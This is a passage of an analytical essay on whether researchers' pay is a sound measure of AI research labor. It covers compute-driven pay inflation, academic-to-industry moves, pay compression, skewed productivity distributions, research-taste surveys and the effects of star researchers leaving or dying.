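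One measure of ability uses neither pay nor lab size. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave research problems to 24 human experts and 20 AI models. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI agent wrote and ran the code for everyone. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. They define experimental taste as efficiency in using compute, so a participant who needs half as much compute as another to reach a given score has twice the taste. On a scale like this, Ana would score about 1.01 relative to her colleague, whichever lab employed her.

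The test involved forty hours on one chip, which is tiny compared with real research at a lab, and someone who is good at small experiments may not be equally good at choosing large ones. Each participant also ran one experiment at a time, so twice the taste means finishing in half the time on the same hardware, which doesn't show that a lab could manage with half as many chips.

Price and ability can diverge widely. In one result, the best AI model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the best human attempts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), but cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did on average. Weighted by cost, the model would count as 0.03 of an expert, about one-seventieth of its weight by taste. The model is cheap partly because Anthropic can run many copies of it, while experienced human researchers are scarce. The price of labor reflects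 how easily an employer could find a substitute, as well as how good the work is.

Pay comparisons within one lab in one year come closest to measuring ability, because everyone works for the same employer with the same total budget. Higher pay should then usually go to better researchers, although the pay ratios can still be far too large, as with Ana's 101.

Even within a lab, some people get more compute than others. Zuckerberg said in the same interview that recruits now ask for as few people reporting to them as possible and "the most GPUs". A researcher on the main training run may earn more than an equally able colleague on a small project. But a lab probably gives the most GPUs to the people it trusts to use them well, so the extra pay that comes with them may still partly reflect ability.

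### When more chips look like better researchers

Growth in computing power can raise pay-weighted headcount even if a lab's staff stay the same. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers and $10 billion of research compute. Ninety of the researchers are ordinary and earn $1 million each. The other ten each get 0.1 percent more out of the lab's compute. That gain is worth $10 million per researcher, and each of them earns $11 million. The payroll is $200 million, or 200 pay-weighted units.

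If the compute budget doubles to $20 billion, the same 0.1 percent is worth $20 million. Each top researcher can now earn $21 million, the payroll rises to $300 million, and the pay-weighted headcount becomes 300. Measured research labor has grown by 50 percent, even though the company has hired no one and its researchers are no more able than before. Meta's forecast suggests that a company's investment can come close to doubling in a year.

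Economists who estimate what drives AI progress usually count computing power and labor as separate inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the staff of leading labs grows two- to threefold. If the measure of labor also rises with computing power, the estimate counts some of the growth in chips twice, once as compute and once as better researchers. Research effort then seems to grow faster than it did, and the estimated return to research is too low.

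Using an ordinary researcher as the reference worker can remove some of this error. Suppose that when the compute budget doubles, the pay of the 90 ordinary researchers also doubles, to $2 million, and the top ten earn $22 million each. Each top researcher still counts as 11 ordinary ones, and the total stays at 200. In Gabaix and Landier's equation for chief executive pay, doubling the size of every firm likewise doubles everyone's pay and leaves the ratios unchanged.

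Comparing top researchers with other researchers at AI labs would be safer than comparing them with a typical educated worker, whose wage has little to do with how many chips a lab owns. But this works only if ordinary researchers' pay keeps up with compute. Many of them have skills that ordinary software companies also want, which ties their pay to a much larger market. The pay of a few famous researchers depends more on what AI labs can afford, so their relative weights may still rise as computing power grows.

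Pay can also rise across the whole market because a few employers decide to pay more. Gabaix and Landier calculate that if a tenth of firms decided to pay twice as much as others of their size, every chief executive's pay would roughly double. If a tenth decided to pay half as much, pay would fall by only 9 percent. Increases spread further because firms that want to pay more outbid others for the best people, and the others must then pay more to keep the managers they have. The numbers depend on estimates for chief executives, but OpenAI's review of technical pay during Meta's campaign looks like a case of the same process.

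The same distortion would work in reverse if investment in AI fell. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that chief executives' pay fell by 28 percent between 2007 and 2009, when the value of their firms fell by 17 percent. Over the next two years, firm value rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent. The executives' ability can't have changed that much in four years. If labs cut their compute budgets in a downturn, a pay-weighted headcount could show a large loss of research labor even if every researcher stayed.

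## Does pay track research output where both can be observed?

Outsiders can't see most of the research done inside AI labs, but many AI scientists publish papers and patents that anyone can count. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States to official records of their earnings from 2001 to 2021. Its data give some support for using pay as a measure of research output among academics, but pay and publications move in opposite directions when someone leaves a university for a company.

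### Linking papers to earnings

Akcigit and colleagues took authors' names and institutions from Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of academic publications. For each author, they searched Census Bureau records for people with that name who lived within 50 miles of the institution. This often produced several candidates, so they checked which one had worked for the institution within two years of the paper's publication. They found a match for 63 percent of author-paper pairs, a rate that barely changed over the two decades.

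Everyone in the sample has published at least one paper, most often on AI or a related subject such as data science or mathematical optimization. The sample includes professors, corporate scientists and PhD students with paid research jobs, but excludes engineers who have trained large models for years without publishing. Some of the optimization specialists may work on problems that have little to do with AI, such as airline scheduling.

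The earnings come from reports that employers file for state unemployment insurance. They include vested shares and income from exercised options, so they are much closer to total compensation than the salaries in visa filings. They leave out unexercised options. Vested shares normally count at their price on the vesting date, so some of the growth in these earnings comes from rising share prices.

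### Universities and companies

The table compares pay at two points in the distribution, in 2015 dollars. "Industry" means every employer outside higher education.

| Point in the distribution | Year | Industry | Academia | Industry ÷ academia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the top 10 percent | 2001 | $236,300 | $183,500 | 1.3 |
| Start of the top 10 percent | 2021 | $517,300 | $185,700 | 2.8 |
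| Start of the top 1 percent | 2001 | $595,000 | $301,000 | 2.0 |
| Start of the top 1 percent | 2021 | $1.94 million | $392,000 | 4.9 |

The gap is smaller for ordinary researchers. Between 2011 and 2021, male researchers earned an average of $158,000 a year in industry and $93,000 at universities, a ratio of 1.7.

In 20 years, the top corporate scientists went from earning twice as much as the top academics to earning five times as much. Growth in companies' computing power, which makes the same researcher worth more to them, is a more likely cause than an equally large change in relative ability. Some of the best academics moved to companies, which would widen the gap in ability. But the share of academics who moved to industry each year only rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent during the 2010s and early 2020s, and that seems too few people to explain such a large change.

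Weighting researchers by pay would also treat pay gaps that may have nothing to do with research as differences in research labor. In industry, the average woman earned 28 percent less than the average man between 2011 and 2021, so she would count as 0.72 of the average man. Differences in age, hours or type of job may explain some of this gap, but earnings records alone can't show that women's research was worth 28 percent less.

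### Before and after a move to industry

Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. Both groups had spent at least four years in academia before moving, and both stayed in the sector they moved to for at least four years. The study does not estimate how much more a scientist with twice as many papers or citations earns, so this comparison is its closest evidence on whether pay tracks research output.

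The table shows the average for researchers who moved to industry divided by the average for those who moved between universities. The second column is approximate because it applies the study's estimated changes, which adjust for age and field, to the unadjusted earlier averages.

| Measure | Two years before the move | Three years after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 0.62 | 0.22 |
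| Earnings | 0.63 | 1.03 |

Before the move, when everyone worked at a university, the future industry researchers published 38 percent less than the other group and earned 37 percent less. Universities may have paid them less because they published less, but career stage could explain the pattern just as well. Academics under 40 leave for industry at about six times the rate of older ones, and younger academics tend to publish less and earn less.

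Three years after the move, the two groups earned about the same, but those in industry published less than a quarter as many papers. An analyst would conclude that the industry group had become much worse at research if they weighted people by papers, but that it had caught up if they weighted people by pay.

Patents make up for some of the missing papers. Researchers who moved to industry received 530 percent more patents than they otherwise would have, but from a base of only 0.06 a year, so they gained about one extra patent every three years while publishing about 1.4 fewer papers each year. The patent estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly twice the original rate to 18 times that rate. The estimated fall in papers is much more precise, at between 57 and 71 percent.

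The timing of the pay rise suggests that much of it was a firm pay premium, which is pay that comes from the employer and not from the worker's own ability. Earnings rose by 34 percent relative to the comparison group in the year of the move, and by 63 percent after three years. A scientist may well improve over three years at a company with better equipment and colleagues, but is unlikely to become a third better within months of changing jobs.

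### Unpublished work

Publication and patent records miss the research that matters most for AI labs. If a scientist finds a way to train a model with half the computing power, the lab may neither publish nor patent it, to keep rivals from learning how the method works. Someone who publishes less after joining a lab may therefore be doing less research, or the lab may be keeping their research secret.

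Papers are a poor substitute for pay because researchers who leave academia sharply reduce their publishing, while their earnings remain on record. Akcigit and colleagues describe these researchers as "exiting the data precisely when their trajectories become most interesting".

The data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT and before Meta's recruitment campaign. Census rules forbid statistics on very small groups, so the study does not compare named labs or identify the few highest-paid scientists. It also can't show whether the best-paid people within a company did its best research, the comparison a pay-weighted headcount relies on most.

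### Pay gaps inside a firm

*Are workers paid their marginal products?* (Frank, 1984) compares differences in pay and productivity between people at the same firm. It argues that pay varies less than productivity, so the best workers earn less than they contribute and the weakest earn more. If the same is true at an AI lab, pay would understate the gap between a great researcher and an average one, which is the opposite of the superstar effect.

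Henderson, in *Status Over Money, Money Over Status*, asks why a worker worth $500,000 to a firm would stay for $350,000 when rivals could profit by offering more. Frank's answer is that people value a high rank among their colleagues and accept lower pay to have it. Friedman (2010), in *Robert Frank Status and Income*, explains that, by the same argument, the firm pays a less productive worker more than their output alone would justify, because that worker raises the relative status of everyone above them, which makes those colleagues happier and cheaper to employ.

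Suppose an ordinary colleague contributes $250,000 and earns $250,000. The top worker in Henderson's example contributes twice as much but would have a pay weight of only 1.4.

Teamwork gives firms another reason to narrow pay gaps. *Cohesiveness, Productivity, and Wage Dispersion* (Levine, 1987) models a firm whose output depends on how well its staff cooperate, and whose staff cooperate less when pay gaps are large. The firm therefore raises the pay of its lower earners until the cost of a further raise equals the benefit from better cooperation. Levine cites about 18 worker-owned plywood mills in the Pacific Northwest that paid every worker-owner the same and achieved large productivity gains. Equal pay at these mills is not evidence that the workers were equally good.

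Levine's model also predicts that a firm forced to pay its top people more will raise other employees' pay too, though by less. OpenAI's retention awards during Meta's campaign fit this prediction, since they went to far more people than Meta was pursuing. But OpenAI may have made the awards simply because it worried that more of its staff would leave.

### How much of a productivity gap reaches pay

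Measuring pay compression requires a rating of each worker's productivity that doesn't depend on their pay. *Wage Compression and the Division of Returns to Productivity Growth* (Frazis and Loewenstein, 2006) uses a 1982 survey in which US employers rated their most recent hire and the typical worker in the same job. The scale ran from zero to 100, where 100 was the most any employee could achieve.

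Employers' ratings contain errors, which would make the link between productivity and pay look weaker than it is. Frazis and Loewenstein corrected for this by predicting productivity from other information, such as relevant experience. They also checked whether employers exaggerated the differences between workers. Among people in the same job, the standard deviation of the ratings was 20 percent of the average, almost the same as in studies that measured physical output.

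Only 32 percent of the difference in starting productivity showed up in starting pay. Because the estimate uses logarithms, it implies that someone twice as productive as a colleague would earn about 25 percent more (2^0.32 ≈ 1.25). When a worker's productivity grew by 10 percent during the first two years, their pay grew by only 2.6 percent.

If the same rule held at an AI lab, a researcher who earned 1.4 times as much as a colleague in the same job would be about 2.9 times as productive. But the rule can't hold at the top of the pay range, because someone who earned 11 times as much would have to be about 1,800 times as productive. The survey covered ordinary jobs and recent hires, few of whom would have had competing offers worth millions.

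Frazis and Loewenstein suggest that firms avoid paying experienced outsiders more than equally skilled people they trained themselves. Meta didn't follow that norm when it offered recruits hundreds of millions of dollars. Pay may therefore understate differences among a lab's ordinary staff and overstate the gap between them and the few people several labs want. Akcigit and colleagues' figures are consistent with pay being less compressed at the top. In industry, the pay threshold for the top 1 percent was 2.5 times the threshold for the top 10 percent in 2001 and 3.8 times in 2021.

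### Accepting less pay to do science

Researchers may also accept a lower salary for work they prefer. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) tested this using job offers to biologists finishing their first postdoc. Some employers let scientists publish, rewarded them for publishing, or let them continue their own projects, while others did not.

A simple comparison of salaries between these employers would be misleading, because better scientists may get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern controlled for differences in ability by comparing different offers to the same person. Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, reports that this part of the data covered 164 offers to 66 people. Across people, offers with more scientific freedom paid slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among offers to the same person, those with more freedom paid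 about 17 percent less, which Williams rounds to 20 percent. The discount also appeared when Stern left out offers from universities.

The sample is small and covers only base salaries in biology. But if AI scientists value freedom as much as these biologists did, that preference would explain some of the pay rise when they leave academia. Adjusting for a discount of this size would reduce the 63 percent increase to about 35 percent.

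Stern's model shows when this discount would distort pay weights:

pay = ability × (b + (s × e − t) × F)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F | 1 if the employer gives scientists freedom to do science, 0 if not |
| b | What a unit of ability is worth in pay at an employer without this freedom |
| e | The extra value a firm gains from each unit of ability by allowing freedom |
| s | The share of that extra value that goes to the scientist |
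| t | How much scientists value the freedom, per unit of ability |

Pay falls with freedom, as Stern found, if t is larger than s × e. Because ability multiplies everything else, the relative pay of two scientists with the same amount of freedom still matches their relative ability, however large the discount. The weights are wrong only when an analyst compares people whose employers give them different amounts of freedom, such as a professor and a corporate scientist.

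### Equal pay for Anthropic's founders

The pay of Anthropic's seven co-founders contains no information about their relative contributions. Gerut reports that, according to the company's registration statement, "each co-founder is paid equal compensation". Each holds 2,185,400 exercisable options and 639,500 RSUs that vest soon after the listing. The pay tables cover only Dario and Daniela Amodei, but the identical holdings suggest that the other five received the same awards.

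In 2026 each of the Amodeis received about 1.4 million new options and 2.9 million RSUs, so the equality isn't just left over from the company's founding. Anthropic says the two are "critical to setting our strategic direction", so it presumably doesn't regard all seven roles as interchangeable.

Equal pay overstates the quality of founders who contribute less than the group's average and understates the quality of those who contribute more. Pay can still measure the group's total contribution correctly, because these errors can cancel out. If the founders' true contributions were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 units and each counted as 4, the total would still be 28. The total would be wrong only if the shared level of pay were too high or too low for the group.

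Founders are also a special case. Robin Ferracone, a pay consultant, told Gerut that equal awards for all founders are unusual and that pay usually becomes more closely linked to position over time. Anthropic's statement about parity concerns executives, so its researchers' pay may vary much more.

### Pay by job level

Large technology companies commonly set a salary range and a standard stock award for each job level. When everyone at a level earns about the same, pay understates the quality of the best people there and overstates the quality of the weakest. Pay can also lag behind changes in ability. If a researcher's work improves greatly in January and the next round of promotions is in December, their pay-based weight will be too low for almost a year.

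The delay matters most at labs that hire many young people who improve quickly. If their pay grew a quarter as fast as their productivity, as in the 1982 survey, much of the improvement would be missing from a pay-weighted headcount.

Promotions reflect the judgment of managers who know a researcher's work well, so the difference in average pay between two levels may still be a good measure of the difference in quality, even if pay differences within a level are not. Pay can also vary at labs with few job titles. At OpenAI, salaries under a single title vary widely.

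### Lower pay for a lab's mission

Some researchers turn down higher offers because they prefer a lab's goals, colleagues or approach to safety, so pay understates their quality. Suppose two equally good researchers could each earn $10 million at Meta. One accepts, while the other takes $8 million at a lab whose mission they support. A measure based on pay would count the second as 0.8 of the first.

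Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock, which suggests that personal wealth is not their main motive, although the pledges aren't legally binding. When people aren't motivated mainly by wealth, the salary they accept is weak evidence of what other labs would pay them.

One reply, based on Stern's method, is to use the offers a person receives instead of the one they accept. Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch, which he refused, is evidence of how much one employer valued him. Such offers rarely become public, and they may include money for things other than research. But if everyone at a lab gives up the same percentage of pay for its mission, only comparisons with other labs are wrong. An error of about 20 percent would also be small compared with the differences that computing power can create.

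### Chinese labs

Chinese labs such as DeepSeek pay less than leading American labs but trail them by only months. Pay taken at face value would therefore understate the quality of Chinese researchers. Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou earns $150,000 and an equally good one in San Francisco earns $600,000. With the San Francisco engineer as the reference worker, a lab with 400 of the Hangzhou engineers would count as having only 100. In Whitfill and Wu's comparison of four labs, such weights would shrink DeepSeek's labor input for reasons unrelated to the quality of its staff.

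Location can change a person's pay-based weight even when their ability stays the same. An engineer who left Hangzhou for the San Francisco job would count as four times as productive on the day they started. The China-born share of AI researchers in US industry rose from 15 percent in 2001 to 2010 to 19 percent in 2011 to 2021, according to Akcigit and colleagues.

The best reply is that pay only has to reflect productivity among people the same employers compete to hire. Many engineers in China can't easily move to California, because of visas or family, so American offers don't push their pay up to the American level. An analyst could avoid the problem by comparing each engineer's pay with that of a reference worker in the same country. This would show the relative quality of DeepSeek's own staff, but the analyst would need other evidence to connect the two countries' scales.

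A lag of a few months is weak evidence for that purpose. A lab that follows others can copy their published methods, which takes less research than inventing them, so a short lag doesn't prove that its researchers are equally good. But if Chinese labs reach similar results with fewer advanced chips, their researchers may be better than the lag suggests.

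## Do a few top researchers account for most of the research?

Epoch AI estimates that the most sought-after AI researchers earn about 30 times as much as most of their colleagues. If contributions were as unequal as pay, the top 1 percent of researchers at a lab would supply about 12 percent of its research. Forecasters who have surveyed lab staff assume a much smaller gap in ability, which would make the figure about 3 percent. Both figures are far below half, but they come from adding up what each person does separately, so they can greatly understate the contribution of someone who decides what hundreds of colleagues work on.

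### Normal, lognormal and power-law distributions

In a normal distribution, most people are close to the average and the numbers fall off evenly on both sides, as with height. This shape arises when many small, independent influences add up. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) report that the value of workers' output has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of at least 40 percent of the average salary. Suppose it is exactly 40 percent, and the average worker's output is worth the average salary. Someone three standard deviations above the average, roughly the best of 740 people, then produces 2.2 times as much as the average worker.

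Output tends to follow a lognormal distribution when the influences on it multiply. The physicist William Shockley argued in 1957 that publishing a paper takes about eight separate abilities, from finding a good problem to making use of criticism. If these abilities multiply, a scientist who is 50 percent better than a colleague at all eight would publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸ ≈ 26). In a lognormal distribution, each standard deviation multiplies output by the same factor. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median is eight times as productive as the median researcher, a researcher one standard deviation above it is twice as productive.

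A power law has a heavier tail. Each time the level of output doubles, the number of people who reach it falls by the same fraction. If a quarter of the people who write at least 10 papers write at least 20, then a quarter of those who write at least 20 write at least 40. The 80/20 rule, in which a fifth of customers buy four-fifths of a product, describes a power law with an especially heavy tail.

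| Distribution of contributions | Best of 740 people, relative to the median | Share of top 1% | Share of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equal | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| Normal, standard deviation 40% of the average | 2.2 | 2% | 17% |
| Lognormal, smaller gap | 3.7 | 3% | 20% |
| Power law, a quarter as many people at twice the output | 19 | 10% | 32% |
| Lognormal, larger gap | 30 | 12% | 44% |
| Power law, 80/20 rule | 163 | 53% | 73% |

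The top 1 percent produce most of the output only in the last row. If productivity is lognormal, the best of 740 people would have to be more than 1,000 times as productive as the median for the top 1 percent to produce half the output.

### Performance in 198 samples

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, tested whether a normal distribution or a power law better describes how performance varies across people. They collected 198 samples covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The power law fit better in 186 of the samples.

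The data on researchers cover papers in the top five journals of each of 54 fields from January 2000 to June 2009. The top 1 percent of authors produced 10 percent of the papers, and the top 5 percent produced 26 percent. If output were normally distributed, about 35 authors in agriculture would have had ten or more papers, but 460 did.

The test compared only two distributions, so it doesn't rule out a lognormal. The authors had written 1.9 papers on average, but about two-thirds had written only one, which makes the median one. The most prolific of the roughly 700 authors had written 26. A lognormal distribution with that 26-fold gap between the median and the top author would give the top 1 percent of authors about 11 percent of the papers, which is close to the actual figure.

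Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that much of the skew came from the choice of measures. In their view, a fair measure should reflect several kinds of behavior and be free of distortion from people's motives. It should also include weak performers as well as strong ones, allow the full range of scores, cover a fixed period, and compare people in similar jobs. When measures came closer to these standards, a normal distribution fit better.

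One of their points is that a sample containing only top performers can look very skewed even when the population it came from isn't. Marritt, in *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, calls this their key demonstration. If you take a normal distribution and keep only the people more than two standard deviations above the average, half of them are within 0.28 standard deviations of the cutoff, while 6 percent are more than a full standard deviation above it.

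The count of journal authors leaves out everyone who tried and failed to publish in a top journal. It also puts a student who published once and left research in the same sample as a professor who worked through the whole decade. O'Boyle and Aguinis partly addressed these problems by comparing athletes on the same team in a single season. The power law still fit better in 84 of 94 comparisons, although no sample had more than 30 athletes.

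To study an AI lab, though, an analyst wants a sample of top performers, because labs hire from the top of the distribution. Suppose ability follows the normal distribution in the table and a lab hires only people at least two standard deviations above the average. The distribution among its staff will be skewed, with many people just above the hiring bar and a few well above it. But it will also be narrow, because someone at three standard deviations will be only 22 percent more productive than someone at the bar (2.2 / 1.8 ≈ 1.22).

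The two sides also disagree about what performance is. Beck and colleagues use the word for what people do at work, while O'Boyle and Aguinis use it for the results of that work. Results are closer to what a measure of research labor should capture, since a lab employs researchers to produce better models. But results also depend on luck, resources and colleagues, so they can be much more unequal than ability.

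### Luck and shared credit

Papers would be unevenly spread even among equally good scientists. If all the researchers in O'Boyle and Aguinis's sample had the same ability and published at random at the same average rate, the top 1 percent would still have written about 3 percent of the papers. They actually wrote 10 percent, so this kind of luck explains only part of the concentration. The 10 percent figure doesn't seem to be peculiar to this sample. In Poland, the top 1 percent of scientists produced about a tenth of the country's research output over three decades, and the top 10 percent produced almost half.

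However, two scientists who start with the same ability can end up with very different records, because early luck can build on itself. A scientist whose first paper happens to succeed finds it easier to get funding and good students, and so publishes more. The sociologist Robert Merton called this the Matthew effect.

Citations depend even more on chance. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) found in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* that a scientist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any paper in their career, from first to last. In their model, a paper's impact is luck, which varies from paper to paper, multiplied by the scientist's ability to make the most of an idea, which stays roughly constant. One famous result is therefore weak evidence of ability, much weaker than a long series of good papers. A lab that bids for a researcher because of a single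 breakthrough may be paying partly for luck.

Historians and sociologists of science have long argued about whether progress depends on a small elite. Nintil, a blog about science and technology, reviews two hypotheses in this debate. Under the Newton hypothesis, leading scientists build mainly on the work of other leading scientists, while under the Ortega hypothesis, they also rely on the work of many ordinary ones. In 1972 Jonathan and Stephen Cole took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and found that about 60 percent of the work these papers cited came from researchers at leading departments, which supports the Newton hypothesis. But scientists may cite a famous colleague when a less famous one did the same work, and they rarely cite the people who built the equipment or cleaned the data.

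Shared credit makes individual counts even less reliable. O'Boyle and Aguinis gave every author full credit for each paper, so a laboratory head who signs 20 papers, each with four colleagues, counts as five times as productive as someone who writes four papers alone. Dividing each paper's credit equally among its authors would give the two people the same count. Equal shares can be wrong too, because the head may have supplied the main idea for all 20 papers or for none. AI labs' technical reports on major models can list hundreds of authors, so neither rule would help much in identifying who contributed most.

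### Estimates of research taste

Forecasters have tried to estimate how much AI researchers differ in research taste by asking lab staff for their opinions. Research taste is skill at choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts how quickly AI could automate its own development. It treats the gap in taste between top and median researchers as one of three factors that determine whether better taste alone would keep AI progress accelerating.

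In an early survey, two members of the project, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025, *Takeoff Forecast*), questioned eight friends who were current or former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, higher than the 4 times they had expected. Better choice of experiments accounted for a 3.25-fold difference. If the factors multiply, everything else, such as faster coding, accounts for a further 1.9-fold difference.

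The project later surveyed 12 people, whose answers were consistent with a lognormal distribution of taste, in which each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount anywhere on the scale. In their answers, the gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top was 1.01 times the gain per standard deviation from the median to the top if they had a field of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 times if they were thinking of 100. One of the model's developers warned against putting much weight on so few answers.

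The AI Futures Project assumes in its model that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, so each experiment they choose is worth about 3.7 times as much. This is close to the 3.25 from the first survey, but the same group produced both numbers, so they are not independent evidence. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters are based on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

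Researchers also find it hard to judge one another's taste. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, focusing on pairs where experienced researchers agreed about which proposal was better. Even so, Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with the test's answers only 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. If experts often disagree about which proposal is better, their estimates of how much better the best people are at choosing must be very rough.

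### The top 1 percent's share

If contributions simply add up and follow a lognormal distribution, the share of the top 1 percent depends only on the gap between the best researchers and the median:

share of top 1% = Φ(σ − 2.326), where σ = ln(gap) / 3

In this formula, the gap is the contribution of a researcher three standard deviations above the median, divided by the median researcher's contribution. The top 1 percent begins 2.326 standard deviations above the median, and Φ(x) is the fraction of a normal distribution that lies below x. The table applies the formula to a lab of 1,000 researchers, first with the assumed gap in taste and then with a 30-fold gap in pay.

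| Step | Taste | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at three standard deviations | 3.7 | 30 |
| ln(gap) | 1.31 | 3.40 |
| σ | 0.436 | 1.134 |
| σ − 2.326 | −1.890 | −1.193 |
| Share of top 1% | 2.9% | 11.7% |
| Total for the lab, in median researchers | 1,100 | 1,900 |
| Supplied by the top ten | 32 | 222 |

The 99.9th percentile is actually 3.1 standard deviations above the median, but using that figure still gives 2.9 percent. Taste is only part of research ability, whereas the 6.25-fold gap from the first survey covers every skill. With that gap, the top 1 percent would supply 4.3 percent of the research.

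Pay weights would make this lab look 73 percent larger than weights based on taste would. They would also count each of the top ten as about 22 median researchers, while the taste-based weights would count each as about three. The superstar effect could explain much of the difference. But adding up individual researchers' weights may also be the wrong way to measure what the top ten do.

### How contributions combine

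Adding up individual contributions is reasonable when people work on separate problems. If 20 engineers each speed up a different part of a training program, the lab benefits from every improvement, and if one engineer leaves, it loses only that person's work.

For some problems, only the best answer counts. If ten researchers each propose a design for the next model, the lab can train only one at full scale. The other nine add little beyond the chance that one of them might have been better.

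In other cases, a research lead who chooses experiments for 100 people affects the value of all their work. If the lead's choices are 3.7 times as valuable as an ordinary colleague's would be, the team produces as much as 370 people would under that colleague.

Finally, in some work, a serious error in one part can ruin the rest. A large training run, for example, needs correct data, stable hardware and working code. Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, uses this idea. If a run has five stages and each has a 95 percent chance of going right, the whole run has a 77 percent chance of success. An exceptional engineer who raises one stage to 99 percent increases the run's chance of success only to 81 percent, while a poor one who lowers a stage to 50 percent reduces it to 41 percent.

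The table shows how much a lab loses if it replaces a star, who contributes 3.7 units, with an ordinary colleague who contributes one, like everyone else in the lab.

| How contributions combine | Loss in a team of 10 | Loss in a lab of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's work adds up | 21% | 0.3% |
| Only the best idea counts | 73% | 73% |
| The star directs everyone else | 73% | 73% |
| The weakest contribution sets the limit | 0% | 0% |

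The 73 percent losses are too high for a real lab, which would have other good researchers who could take over when its best one left. If taste follows the lognormal distribution above, the best of 1,000 researchers is typically about 13 percent better than the second best. A lab that promoted the second best would lose about 12 percent of its output. With the 30-fold gap, it would lose a little over a quarter.

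AI labs probably combine all four patterns. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical lab as splitting its experimental computing power among many teams, which test ideas at small scale. The most promising ideas go on to larger tests, and those that pass become part of the main training run. Small improvements from different teams can add up. When teams propose competing designs, the result depends on the best one, and an error in the main training run can spoil everyone's work. Senior researchers influence all of this by deciding which teams get computing power.

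Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate implies that top researchers influence a lab's speed more than they would if it were the sum of individual contributions. They think a real lab would be 2.5 times as fast if everyone were as good as its best researcher. Since an all-best lab would be 6.25 times as fast as an all-median one, the real lab must be 2.5 times as fast as the all-median lab. If speed were a sum, a lognormal distribution with the same 6.25-fold gap would make the real lab only 1.2 times as fast. The 2.5 is a guess, however, which assumes that a real lab is halfway between the two extremes.

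The newer AI Futures Model goes back to averaging. It sets a lab's research taste to the average across all its researchers, so the few best people count only in proportion to their numbers. One reader objected that the best researchers also set the direction for everyone else. A developer replied that the team had meant to try a different rule but ran out of time.

This is a serious argument for using pay as a measure. If a lead with 3.7 times the usual taste makes a team of 100 produce what 370 ordinary people would, the lead adds the work of 270 people. Paying the lead 30 times an ordinary salary would then understate their value to the lab. But that gain depends on the position as much as the person. The same researcher working alone would add only the work of 3.7 people, and not everyone in a lab can be a lead.

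### After a star scientist dies

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) measured the influence of leading scientists on their colleagues by studying the collaborators of 112 leading life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active. An unexpected death has little to do with how well the scientist's collaborators were doing, so a later change in their work probably resulted from it. The study compared these collaborators with similar scientists whose star co-authors were still alive.

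After the star's death, the collaborators' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent on average and did not recover. The drop was larger for collaborators who worked on topics similar to the star's. Working in the same place mattered less, which suggests that the collaborators lost a source of ideas more than help with everyday tasks.

Small losses can add up when a star has many collaborators. If a scientist had 50 collaborators and each lost 6 percent of their output, the total loss would equal the output of three collaborators, on top of the star's own. A count of the star's papers would not include this loss. But a decline of 5 to 8 percent is much smaller than one would expect if the collaborators had depended on the star for most of their ideas.

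When a star researcher dies, the field as a whole may lose less than the star's collaborators do. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star's death, collaborators published less in the star's field but outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were also unusually likely to become highly cited. Some stars had apparently discouraged newcomers with different ideas, so their deaths made it easier for outsiders to contribute.

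An AI lab differs from academic biology in ways that could make a star researcher matter more or less. Its staff share code, computing power and a few large projects, so one person's bad decision can affect everyone. But if a star leaves, the lab keeps their code and experimental records and can assign someone else to the work the next day.

### When senior researchers leave

AI researchers rarely die in mid-career, but they often change jobs. In 2024, OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in May, its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in September, and Alec Radford in December. It still released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. One could read these releases as evidence that none of the three was essential.

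The main problem with that conclusion is that a lab keeps researchers' ideas after they leave. OpenAI listed Sutskever among the contributors to o1, although he had left four months before its release. If an idea takes 18 months to get from a first experiment to a finished model, a departure will have little effect on a lab's products for 18 months. In a more extreme case, all eight researchers whose 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, had left Google by 2023, but the company kept building transformers. The price Google paid to bring back one of them, Noam Shazeer, suggests that it expected more from him than the ideas it already had.

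Growth can also hide the loss of researchers. If a lab would have doubled its research output in a year but loses people who supply 10 percent of it, its output still grows by 80 percent (2 × 0.9 = 1.8). Outsiders could not detect the loss without knowing how fast the lab would otherwise have grown.

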